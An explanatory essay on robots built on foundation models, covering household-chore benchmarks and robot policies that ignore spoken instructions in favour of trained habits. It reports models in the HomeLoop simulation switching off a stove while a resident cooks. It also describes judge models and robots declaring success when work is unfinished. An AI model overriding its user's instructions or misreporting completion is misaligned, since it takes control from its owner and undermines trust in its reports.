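# Why Robots Built on Foundation Models Still Need Human Instruction, and How People Give It

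## Robots built on foundation models, and what an instruction is

For most of the history of robot learning, researchers built a separate system for each robot, task and environment, according to Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Since 2023, many laboratories have instead started with a large general model trained on text and images from the web and adapted it to move a robot. A person can ask such a robot in ordinary words to clear a table that appears nowhere in its training data.

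*ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about instructing robots by editing pictures of a room, gives three reasons why people will still have to tell robots built on foundation models how to do things, even as the robots improve. The robots' abilities are limited, their general training may miss what a particular household wants, and people want to keep control over what a robot does. In the paper's example, someone asks a robot to wash the dishes, and it follows a standard routine of putting everything in the dishwasher and then in the cupboard. But the owner washes her delicate glasses by hand and likes the clean dishes arranged in a certain way, so she has to step in.

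### Policies and vision-language-action models

A policy is the rule or network that turns what a robot observes, and what people tell it, into actions. Kadam and Parsa write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction in words, and $q_t$ for the state of the robot's body, such as its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. The output $A_t$ is a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, which the robot carries out before it queries the network again.

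The instruction is one of several inputs to the network, alongside the camera images. The formula doesn't set how much weight the network gives the instruction, which depends on what training rewarded. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the camera view changes at every step but the instruction stays the same for the whole task.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose "foundation" partly because such a model is incomplete and people still have to build on it. They also warned that every system adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects.

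For robots, much of that building is teaching the model to move. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) showed one way to do this and coined the name vision-language-action model, or VLA, for a policy that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. They started with models that answer questions about pictures. They divided each dimension of the arm's motion into 256 steps, so that each action became a string of eight whole numbers, and trained the model to produce those numbers as if they were words. Each training example paired the question "What action should the robot take to do this task?" with the numbers as the answer. The robot recordings came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months, and the team mixed them with the original web data so that the model would keep its general knowledge.

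RT-2 kept much of its knowledge from the web. It could put an object on a particular number or icon, though no robot recording contained such a request, and one variant picked out a rock as an improvised hammer. But its physical skills stayed within the range of those in the robot recordings. This limit matters for washing the crystal glasses. Web text presumably describes how to wash crystal by hand, and a model can get the idea from it, but the motion of turning a thin stem under a tap has to come from another source.

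RT-2's successors learn from far more robot data, but the split between knowledge and motion remains. π0, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. Kadam and Parsa report that when the developers of the later π0.5 removed parts of its training data to see what each contributed, data from other robots and places proved important for working in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant.

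### Agentic robots

The other design in use in late 2026 is the agentic robot, in which a general model plans, calls on skills, checks the result and chooses what to do next. The model produces the motion itself only sometimes, or not at all. The 2025 review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* counts a system as a VLA only if it generates control commands directly, which excludes systems whose general model just picks from ready-made skills.

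*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), by Grid Robotics, divides the work into layers that run at very different speeds. In the top layer, a general model, with software that supplies its memory and tools, interprets the request and makes the decisions. A frontier model may take from several seconds to tens of seconds per decision. The skills in the layer below may themselves be VLAs, and in some commercial robots they run at roughly 5 to 200 cycles a second. In the bottom layer, a controller running at 50 to 1,000 cycles a second keeps the body stable and the joints on track, even while the top layer is still processing.

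The paper's worked example is a request to find the red cup and bring it to the dining table. The top layer breaks this into locating, grasping, carrying and placing. While the hand is closing on the cup, the user interrupts and asks for the blue cup instead. The robot has to cancel the grasp, confirm that the arm has stopped, look again and make a new plan. Then the grasping skill reports success on the blue cup, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf, so the robot views it from another side and tries a different grip.

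After each call, the top layer should check whether the skill accepted the request, whether it finished, whether the physical effect occurred, and whether that effect is what the user wanted. The last check is the hardest, because a clean glass fresh from the dishwasher can pass the other three and still not be what the user wanted. If the evidence is inconclusive, the robot looks again or asks.

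Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Robots*, define the design in much the same way. Their example is a robot that opens a drawer, checks that it has opened, and only then reaches inside. A robot that only predicts its next movement does not qualify. They add that "agentic" refers to how a system organises its decisions and does not mean that the robot needs no human guidance.

It is too early to say which design works better. In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, Qin and colleagues cite a result from RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, on which OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time without any training on those tasks. The best trained policy they list succeeded 19.34% of the time. Astra's result is remarkable for a model that wasn't built to control robots, but its lead is only about three percentage points, and both systems fail about four times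 in five. Qin and colleagues also caution that evaluations of Astra on RoboDojo differed in the background knowledge they gave the model and the number of actions they allowed.

Commercial robots often mix the designs. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest robot model as its most capable VLA. But Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that when humanoid robots use it to sort car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories, a separate reasoning model follows the workflow while the action model moves the arms and hands. Single networks can mix the designs too. π0.5 writes out its next subtask in words before it moves, whereas Helix, a model from the company Figure AI, has a slow part that sends its fast part an internal code no user could read. This difference may matter more to the person giving instructions than what the design is called,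 because she can object to a subtask written in words.

### Instructions, commands and programs

An instruction is anything a person conveys to a robot, before or during a task, to determine what it does or how. It can be a spoken sentence, a push on a joystick, a drag across a picture or a demonstration. Mahadevan and colleagues divide instructions into commands, which the robot carries out at once, and programs, which it stores and can carry out repeatedly. Commands may be discrete, like a sentence, or continuous, as in teleoperation, where a person steers the robot from moment to moment.

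The same words can be a command or a program. "Wash the glasses by hand" is a command if it applies to tonight's dishes, and a program if the robot should retain it and apply it every evening from now on. Most VLAs can't store the rule. They act on the current images, instruction and body state, so a robot that obeyed on Monday may well load the glasses into the dishwasher on Tuesday. Someone has to repeat the command or retrain the policy, or a component outside the policy has to store the rule and supply it again. An agentic robot's memory is an obvious candidate, since in the Grid Robotics design it carries the user's preferences from one session to the next.

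A preference is what a particular person wants among several acceptable ways of doing a task. She has it whether or not she mentions it, and an instruction is one way a robot might learn of it. Many households put their wine glasses in the dishwasher, so a robot that does this doesn't lack skill, even if its owner would rather it washed them by hand, whereas dropping a glass is a failure in any home.

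Whatever form an instruction takes, Mahadevan and colleagues break the act of instructing into four parts:

1. capturing what the user intends;
2. translating that intent into a command or program;
3. presenting the result to the user for confirmation or feedback;
4. executing it.

Each part can go wrong in its own way. Suppose the owner says "be careful with the good glasses". She means that the robot should wash them at the sink, but she doesn't mention the sink or say which glasses are good, so the first difficulty is capturing her intent. A robot that guesses correctly about the sink may still translate "good glasses" into everything made of glass, including the tumblers. If it shows her the plan, she can remove the tumblers. Even when the plan is correct, the robot can still snap the stem of a glass while carrying it out.

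Confirmation is the part designers most often leave out. Teleoperation usually has no separate step for it, since the person watches the arm move. Commands in language allow for confirmation, but Mahadevan and colleagues observe that systems often skip it. A VLA that goes straight from sentence to motion makes confirmation harder still, because it translates and executes the command in the same pass through the network and produces nothing in between that it could show the person. An agentic robot has a list of subtasks, which it could show the owner before it touches the first glass. An owner whose glasses are crystal may value that chance to check the plan more than a slightly higher average success rate.

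### Feeling in control and being in control

The third reason, the wish for control, covers both the feeling of control and actual control, and a person can have one without the other. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) defines the sense of agency as the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. The term describes what the robot's user feels, despite its similarity to "agentic robot," which is a kind of machine. Actual control is the degree to which a person's instruction changes what the robot does.

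People can feel in control when they are not. Moore gives the example of buttons at pedestrian crossings. A survey in New York found that most of them did nothing because timers ran the lights, yet few people who press them notice. A robot can produce the same effect by accident. If its owner tells it to put the plates in the dishwasher and it would have put them there anyway, she has good reason to feel in charge, even though her words made no difference. To find out whether she has any control, she would have to ask for something else and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

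People can also cause an outcome without immediately feeling that they did. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports experiments in which people who gave a computer an instruction had an immediate feeling of agency over its first response but not over the final outcome. When asked afterwards, they judged themselves to be the cause, provided the instruction was specific and the outcome meant something to them. So the owner may have caused a row of glasses to be washed by hand, yet have little immediate feeling of having done so. Evidence that an interface strengthens this feeling is therefore not evidence that the robot obeys more faithfully, or vice versa.

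### Why the three reasons differ in kind

Mahadevan and colleagues state their three reasons in one sentence, as the motive for building an interface, and do not defend them at length. The reasons differ in kind, although they are listed as if they were alike, and imagining a better robot makes the difference clear.

Even a dishwashing robot with perfect hands would need to learn what its owner prefers. It would no longer chip anything, so limited ability would no longer be a reason to instruct it. But it would still put the delicate glasses in the dishwasher if it had no information that its owner wants something else. The original wording, that training data may not capture a user's "environments or preferences", is a little too generous because it groups two different gaps. A robot can find out where the cupboards are by opening them, but it can't find out that way whether the owner would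 rather have the glasses washed slowly at the sink than quickly in the machine. It might work this out from watching her wash them, but the information would still come from her.

Now suppose the robot has all of that too, and keeps it up to date as she changes her mind. The only remaining reason to instruct it is what the paper calls "simply the desire for users to maintain control". Neither skill nor information removes this desire, because it concerns who decides, not how the glasses turn out.

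A fair objection is that if the robot already does exactly what she would have asked for, her instruction changes nothing and seems unnecessary. The best reply is that she controls the robot only if it would have acted differently had she told it to. Two robots might both wash her glasses in the sink tonight, though one would have put them in the dishwasher if she had said so and the other would have used the sink regardless. The result is the same, but she controls only the first robot. Whether she cares about this depends on her, not on the robot, and somebody who never wants to think about dishes again may not care at all. The argument from control would therefore hold however much robots improved, but only for people who want control and for the tasks over which they want it.

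Improving robots' abilities may also worsen the problem of preferences before easing it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes increasingly broad kinds of work that people could give a robot, from a single movement to a whole task, a coordinated workflow, and finally a standing role such as looking after breakfast. A person who directs a robot one movement at a time settles every detail herself, but if she tells it to keep the kitchen in order, that one instruction covers hundreds of choices she never mentioned, including what happens to the glasses.

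The reasons for instructing a robot also call for different kinds of instruction. When a robot is about to fail, a person needs to correct it or take over immediately. When she has a preference, she would like to state it once and have the robot remember it, so a program suits it well. To keep control, she needs a channel that stays open and that the robot obeys, even if she doesn't use it for weeks.

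In a real kitchen, the cause of a robot's mistake can be hard to identify. A robot that puts crystal in the dishwasher may be unable to wash a thin stem by hand, may lack the information that this owner wants it to, or may have been told plainly and followed its usual routine anyway. Training on more glassware could fix the first problem and an instruction from the owner could fix the second, but in the third case she has already given that instruction.

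## What these robots still cannot do alone in a home

Limited ability is the easiest of the three reasons to test, because testers can give a robot a chore and see whether it finishes. Robots did better on such tests in 2026 than in 2025, but none of the results comes close to what a household would need from an unsupervised robot. The scores also depend heavily on what the testers count as success and on how closely the test resembles the robot's training.

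### Figure's trial in 30 homes

Adcock (2026), the chief executive of Figure AI, announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without any new training. The robots were humanoids running Helix 2.5, and their chores were tidying toys in a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), the robot had to put each of 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the four corners came within an inch of meeting. To make the bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third and leave the fabric smooth. There was no partial credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if anyone had to step in for safety.

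Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Levi's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* ("Figure's Approach Is Built on Pretraining"). A network with the same design and chore data, but without pretraining on the company's huge collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks, succeeded about 9% of the time. The comparison looks fair, since only the pretraining differed and the evaluations were blind, and it is good evidence that video of people helps a robot cope with unfamiliar homes.

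The 56% score covers only familiar chores, though the homes and objects were new to the robot. As Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out, Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle an oven or a crystal glass. Figure also chose the chores and ran the trial itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review. If the 420 attempts were independent, luck could have moved the score by only about five points either way, so the choice of chores probably matters more.

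### Unfamiliar kitchens, objects and tasks

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting, as a bigger challenge for robotics than dexterity. Simulation is a convenient way to measure generalisation because testers can run the same policy in familiar and unfamiliar conditions as often as they like.

The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, tests robot policies on 44 simulated tasks, such as sorting objects by colour or putting fruit in a microwave. The policies learn from demonstrations in front of a simulated green screen. The testers then change the lighting, background and table surface, and for some tasks also the objects, the wording of the instruction or the gripper. A program with access to the true state of the scene decides whether each subtask succeeded. The best of four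 policies succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

These scores come from simulation, so the result in a real kitchen would probably not be exactly 34.3%. But X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data, which suggests that a policy's simulated score is a reasonable guide to how it compares on real hardware.

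Even small changes to a robot's hardware can make it less reliable, and in a family home its camera will get knocked sooner or later. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an experiment, also in simulation, in which testers changed only the hardware and its set-up, including the camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. At the harshest setting, the pooled success rate of eight VLAs fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

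New tasks are harder still. In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) trained four policies on 300 simulated kitchen tasks and recorded how often each completed a task in full. The best policy completed single-skill tasks, such as opening a drawer, 43.0% of the time. It completed tasks that combine several skills 9.6% of the time if it had trained on them and 4.4% if it hadn't, even though the kitchens came from the training set. The policies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would presumably score higher.

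Homes also differ in what is happening inside them. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house with a robot, networked devices and residents who cook, sleep and go out. When the smoke alarm sounds, a pan may be about to ignite or already burning, someone may just be frying dinner, or the sensor may be broken. A general model has to work out which it is and act accordingly. It succeeds only if it passes every check in the episode. When someone is just frying dinner, for instance, the stove must stay on throughout and the robot mustn't call the emergency services. The simulator simplifies walking and grasping, so HomeLoop mostly tests judgement.

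ElMallah and colleagues ran one model, Gemma 4 31B, in ten further homes. It passed 73 of 174 combinations of home and task, or 42.0%, against 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the main house. A scripted agent with access to the simulator's state had solved all 174, so every combination was feasible. Gemma had taken no forbidden actions in the main house, but it took them in 15 episodes in the new homes. In seven of the eight homes that included the cooking task, it switched off the stove while the resident was cooking. Testing only in the main house would have missed this failure. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the test covered one model, with one run per combination.

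GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the six models in the main house, 61.9%, but it made the stove mistake there too. Whether there was a fire or a cook, it switched off the stove within 0.6 simulated seconds of the alarm, before taking any pictures. It identified the cook about 15 seconds later. In the task with the overheating pan, the oil doesn't ignite until 170 seconds after the alarm, so there is time to look first.

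Across all six models, 42 of 122 failed episodes included a forbidden action and 16 omitted a required one. HomeLoop counts the two errors equally, which is debatable. An unneeded intervention that leaves dinner cold does much less harm than a missed one that lets the kitchen burn, so an owner might well prefer a robot that intervenes too readily. The models were also poor at unprompted chores. ElMallah and colleagues expected them to lock up after the resident left the house, and none did.

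### What GPT-6 Astra changed

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that within weeks of OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026, general models with suitable software around them had matched or beaten purpose-trained policies on many robot benchmarks. The narrow win on RoboDojo was one example. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge shows in more detail how a general model does this and what it costs.

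The challenge is a competition in a simulator, with 100 household tasks ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Each task has a list of conditions that must hold at the end. An attempt is a full success if it meets all of them, and otherwise scores the fraction it met. The robot gets one and a half times as long as the average human demonstration took. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came ninth, which completed 27.3% of attempts in full and averaged 0.446 on the fractional score. Since eight entries placed higher, this result isn't the limit of what robots could do. The team measured its own score because the organisers re-ran only the top entries on their private tests.

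Most of the entry was a single VLA, which averaged 0.392 when it ran alone. On 14 tasks where it was weak, the team had Astra control the robot instead, and the average on those tasks rose from 0.108 to 0.639. Astra had practised on separate training versions of each task. It tried one difficult part at a time, such as a grasp, and checked whether the goal conditions held. When it kept failing, it compared its motion with human demonstrations, and when something worked, it wrote down a recipe. This practice didn't change the model's weights. During the test, Astra wrote short programs that sent the arm one goal at a time, and a conventional controller turned each goal into motion.

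That is a large improvement, but the team chose the 14 tasks partly because Astra had done better on them in trials, so 0.639 does not measure its performance on housework in general. Astra was also slow. A typical attempt took 0.63 hours, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars. As in many of these tests, the simulated world stood still while the model computed its next move, whereas a pan on a real stove would keep heating. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an estimate that RoboDojo required an average of 55 minutes of computation for 8 to 76 seconds of commanded motion.

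Astra's failures were mostly physical. It had trouble with pouring and other quick movements, sometimes placed things inaccurately or knocked them over, and could get stuck in a loop when a task looked finished but wasn't. Larchenko and colleagues think more practice would fix much of this. They may be right, but they had the system working for only a day or two before the deadline, so they had little chance to test the idea.

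### Breaking down, correcting and taking over

The help a robot needs varies widely. An owner might tell it which step comes next, correct one mistake and let it carry on, or guide it through the whole chore.

Breaking a task into steps helps a robot that can do each step but can't string them together. The fall in success from 43.0% to 9.6% in RoboCasa365 looks more like the result of unreliable steps. If each step worked 43% of the time, independently of the others, a two-step task would succeed about 18% of the time and a three-step task about 8%, even if a person told the robot the right next step every time.

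Robots still make planning errors, but these seem to be becoming less common. Larchenko and colleagues labelled the failures on ten tasks from both years of the challenge. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7 episodes (an episode with several causes counted fractionally towards each), while failures of dexterity rose slightly, from 29.8 to 32.2, partly because a robot that gets the order right reaches the fiddly parts more often. General models can now do much of the planning, and where they can't, some newer VLAs accept spoken coaching one step at a time. Better models will probably replace human help with planning before they replace other kinds of help.

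A correction addresses a smaller part of the task, such as telling the robot to try again from the left after its grasp slips. Corrections matter because, as Larchenko and colleagues found, a single failed grasp ended many episodes, and the human demonstrations contained almost no examples of recovering from one. The team had people steer the robot out of 70 failures and added those recordings to its training data. The average score on setting up a coffee station rose from 0.267 to 0.367, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.131).

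The team also tried corrections during the task. A second model monitored the cameras, and when the policy got stuck, Astra took control for a short recovery and then returned control to the policy. The team found no gain it could attribute to this. On two tasks, attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors, all eight attempts scored zero because the policy still couldn't do the precise step after each recovery. A person giving the corrections would have run into the same problem, since a correction is worth giving only if the robot can do the rest of the task.

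When a home robot can't do a chore alone, a person has to take over. 1X sells this help as part of its humanoid home robot, NEO. The robot costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, and the company promises only "basic autonomy" on arrival. The NESS (2025), a sceptics' website, quotes 1X's offer to let owners schedule a company expert to guide NEO through any chore it doesn't know. The site adds that early reports suggest this includes practically every domestic chore.

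Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that the expert operators wear virtual-reality headsets and steer the robot at times the owner has booked, working from a list of tasks she has chosen. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that NEO probably can't handle tasks longer than 30 seconds by itself. Its software may well have improved since these early accounts, but the company's decision to employ remote operators suggests that it doesn't expect NEO to do chores like laundry unaided.

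NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, even when a skilled operator takes over. Takeover also raises a privacy concern because the operator sees and hears the home through the robot. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* mentions controls over when operators connect and what they may do, as well as the chief executive's admission that the arrangement is "not for everyone". The Robot Report suggests that 1X should embrace remote operation and sell NEO as a way for people to do housework from a distance.

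The limited ability of robots shows that they need human instruction, but not that it must come from the people they live with. If NEO can't fold a shirt, a stranger in California can guide it remotely. The owner would still have to tell that person which glasses she washes by hand.

### How reliable a robot would have to be

All of these limits may be temporary. On the 50 tasks that appeared in both years of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the fractional score of Larchenko and colleagues' trained policy rose from 0.260 to 0.371, with less time per attempt. Astra then made a much bigger jump on the hardest tasks within about two months of its release. Nothing in these results suggests that any chore is impossible for a robot to learn. Engineers will probably overcome robots' current failures, so those failures are a weak basis for claiming that robots will always need human instruction.

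The bet could take a while to settle, though, because a household needs far more than a majority of successes. Suppose a robot does five chores a day. At 56% it fails about twice a day. At 99% it fails roughly once every three weeks, and at 99.9% about twice a year. Scoring whole chores makes the climb look steep, and in a sense it is. If a robot puts away each of $n$ toys with the same probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, it clears the room with probability

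$$P = p^n$$

To clear a room of 14 toys 56% of the time, a robot must succeed with about 96% of the toys it handles, missing one in 25. To clear the room 99% of the time, it can miss only about one in 1,400.

How reliable a household robot needs to be depends on the damage its mistakes could do. Most people could live with a toy left under the sofa every other week. With crystal, one breakage a month is too many, and with a stove, even a 99.9% success rate may not be enough. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, assesses what robots can do, it also considers speed, cost and how they fail. How they fail matters a great deal here. A robot that stops and asks when it's stuck can be useful at a 90% success rate, though it still depends on human instruction. If a robot leaves a job half done and reports success, someone has to check its work every time.

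Robots are not yet good at catching their own failures. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that general models used to judge robot tasks tend to declare success when the visual evidence is ambiguous. It also cites a calculation that if every alarm means stopping and resetting the robot, even an idealised failure detector can raise false alarms only 2.0% to 3.3% of the time before the wasted resets outweigh the benefit. With a limit that low, a robot can rarely stop to ask when it's only slightly unsure.

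A robot's average success rate over many homes can also mislead the owner of one. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time overall might succeed only half the time in her narrow kitchen. A robot that improves overall can also get worse at particular tasks. Larchenko and colleagues saw their score for cooking bacon drop from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten tests in 2026, the tray sat on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in all the training demonstrations. The lower shelf can't be the whole explanation, because the other three tests also scored zero. Even so, someone who had watched the robot cook bacon in 2025 would not have thought to warn it about the shelf.

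This reason for instruction will probably disappear one chore at a time. Chores involving towels and toys may come first, because the robot can try again and a failure does little harm. Rare, delicate or dangerous jobs will take longer, and as robots master the easy chores, people will give them harder ones that they will again need help with. In a given home, the reason no longer applies to a chore once the owner has stopped checking the result and has no cause to regret it.

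## When the robot ignores the instruction

A robot can score well on an ordinary test without following instructions. If testers only ask for the task the robot learned in a given scene, a robot that obeys and a robot that repeats its training get the same score. To tell them apart, testers need a counterfactual instruction, which asks for a different but feasible task in the same scene. Policies that succeed more than 95% of the time on standard tests do very badly on counterfactual instructions.

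### Why training rewards acting from the image alone

The problem starts with how people collect robot data. An operator usually sets up a scene and performs one task there repeatedly, so every recording of that scene carries the same instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that a policy can then infer the instruction from the picture. If a cabinet in view almost always comes with "open the cabinet", a policy can make the right movement by learning to open any cabinet it sees, without using the instruction.

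*APT* (2026) works out how little such a policy loses. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction still is once the image is known. It caps the information that the instruction can add about the action:

$$0 \le H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

Suppose 95% of the recordings with wine glasses on the counter show someone loading the dishwasher, and 5% show someone washing them by hand. The cap is then about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. A policy that never uses the instruction can come within that amount of the full policy's training error, and it is simpler to learn, so training tends towards it. If all the recordings show the dishwasher, the cap is zero and using the instruction does not reduce training error.

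Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, call this a vision shortcut and describe it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(a \mid v, \ell) \;\propto\; P(a \mid v) \times P(\ell \mid v, a)$$

The probability of an action given both the scene and the instruction is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is how likely the action is in this scene before anyone has said anything, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action.

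In the kitchen with the wine glasses, the first factor is 0.95 for the dishwasher and 0.05 for the sink. The owner says "wash them by hand". A policy that has learned what this means might set the second factor, how well the sentence fits each action, at 0.02 for the dishwasher and 0.9 for the sink. The products are 0.019 and 0.045, so the probability of the sink rises from 5% to about 70%. But if the policy has never learned to connect the sentence with one action rather than the other, the second factor is the same for both, and the probability of the dishwasher stays at 95%.

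A VLA doesn't calculate these two factors separately, so the formula is only a way to think about the fault. It shows how a robot can understand the instruction in some sense and still do the wrong thing, because a strong enough habit outweighs a weak response to the words.

### Taking the instruction away

One way to look for the shortcut is to measure how well a policy does without instructions. Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on images alone and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions.

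They then repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In three of its four groups, each scene has only one task, and the image-only policy succeeded between 86.0% and 99.6% of the time, close to the full policy. In the fourth group, several tasks share one layout of bowls, stove and drawer, and the image-only policy fell to 9.8%, while the full policy reached 97.4%. The full policy's result is encouraging because it means this kind of network does learn to use the words when the image doesn't show which task to do.

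Their third experiment is less convincing. On two large collections of real-world recordings, the image-only policy had a training error of 0.13, more than 50% higher than the full policy's 0.08, yet Lian and colleagues call the two comparable. In an unfamiliar simulator, the image-only policy almost never succeeded, while the full policy succeeded 55.2% of the time, so the instructions evidently mattered a good deal there.

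An image-only policy that does well on a test shows only that the test doesn't require language. A policy trained with instructions might still use them, so Fang and colleagues tested trained policies with the instruction deleted. On the standard LIBERO tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, so it still did the intended task about half the time without being told what it was. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an older open policy, fell to 69.1%, and that of π0 fell to 18.5%.

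### Asking for something else

The harder test is to ask for a different task. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF by writing 50 new tasks for LIBERO's existing scenes. Some of the tasks name an object that had only been part of the background, and others involve objects the policy never handled in its LIBERO training. The team ran each task 50 times and counted how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, how often the robot completed the new task, and how often it completed the old one instead.

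π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%. It performed the old training task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT was much worse: it completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%.

The 13.2% partly reflects clumsiness, since a robot can reach for the right object and drop it. The 60.9% is harder to attribute to clumsiness, because in those trials the robot was skilled enough to finish a task but did the wrong one.

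A further experiment supports this reading. On the 15 tasks that name former background objects, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task used and kept the instructions the same. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Removing an object also makes a scene less cluttered, which may explain some of the gain but is unlikely to explain a doubling. The robot could apparently have followed the instruction in many of the original trials.

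LIBERO is a narrow training set, and a policy trained on thousands of kitchens should have weaker habits in any one of them. Fang and colleagues therefore also tested π0.5 on a real arm. In each scene, they gave it 20 demonstrations of one task and usually a single demonstration of each alternative. The imbalance was deliberate, but a household robot that has done the same chore every evening might have similarly uneven data.

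The results varied a lot from scene to scene. With three drinks cans on the table, the robot took the familiar Coke in only one of the 20 trials where it was asked for Sprite or Fanta. With three identical cups in a row, it took the familiar middle cup in 15 of the 20 trials where it was asked for the left or right one. The robot made other errors on longer tasks. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, it often kept that order when told to reverse it. When told to move only the apple, it frequently then moved the banana too. An owner might well have the same problem when she wants her robot to stop halfway through a routine.

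### Making the words count for more

Fang and colleagues' remedy leaves the trained policy as it is and changes how the robot uses its output. At each step the robot calculates two movements, one with the instruction ($a_{\text{cond}}$) and one without it ($a_{\text{uncond}}$). The difference between them is the effect of the words, and the method enlarges it:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

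Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary policy, and $\omega = 0$ gives one that ignores the instruction. The team used $\omega = 1.5$ for π0.5.

Suppose a tumbler is to the right of the robot's hand and a wine glass is to the left. Without an instruction, the hand would move 4 cm right, towards the familiar tumbler. With the instruction "pick up the wine glass", it would still move right, but only 1 cm. The instruction has therefore shifted the movement 3 cm to the left. Multiplying that shift by $\omega = 1.5$ gives 4.5 cm, so the hand now moves 0.5 cm left, towards the wine glass. With $\omega = 3$, it would move 5 cm left and perhaps overshoot. The team found that too large a value makes the robot's movements less accurate.

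There are two ways to get the movement the robot would make without an instruction. One is to run the same policy with the instruction deleted, which needs no extra training. The other is to train a second, image-only policy, which takes a few hours on a set of powerful processors. The results for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF were as follows.

| Method | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
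|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Same policy, instruction deleted | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Separate image-only policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Guidance without a separate policy adds 9.7 percentage points to the first measure and 3.6 to the second, while guidance with one adds 15.5 and 8.5. Even with the separate policy, the robot does the old task more often than the instructed one. On the real arm, guidance raised the success rate by 17.2 points on average. It helped less with the row of cups, where the robot took the middle cup in 12 of 20 trials, down from 15.

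The method can't help if the instruction has no effect on the movement, because it then has no difference to enlarge. It also can't supply a missing skill. It runs fast enough for practical use, taking about 130 milliseconds per batch of movements, compared with 80 without it.

More varied training data may matter more than any of this. On four of the real-arm tasks, π0.5 without guidance succeeded in 8 of 40 trials after training on 20 demonstrations of the usual task and one of each alternative, and in 22 of 40 after training with two of each alternative. Guidance raised these totals to 20 and 30. The numbers are small, but the gain from one more demonstration of each alternative is striking.

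Lian and colleagues also think the lasting solution is to record more scenes in which several tasks are possible. Because a great deal of one-task data already exists, they propose a way to train on it with less damage. Their method, LangForce, has the network predict each movement twice during training, once from the images alone and once from the images and the instruction. An extra term in the training objective favours internal representations of the action that make the instruction easier to guess than the image does. The term does not reward a representation that would be the same for any instruction.

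In the unfamiliar simulator, LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real arm trained to pick up four kinds of vegetable in one scene, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary version. These figures count completed tasks, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from following instructions better and how much from grasping better. A counterfactual test would have been more informative.

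### Which words make a difference

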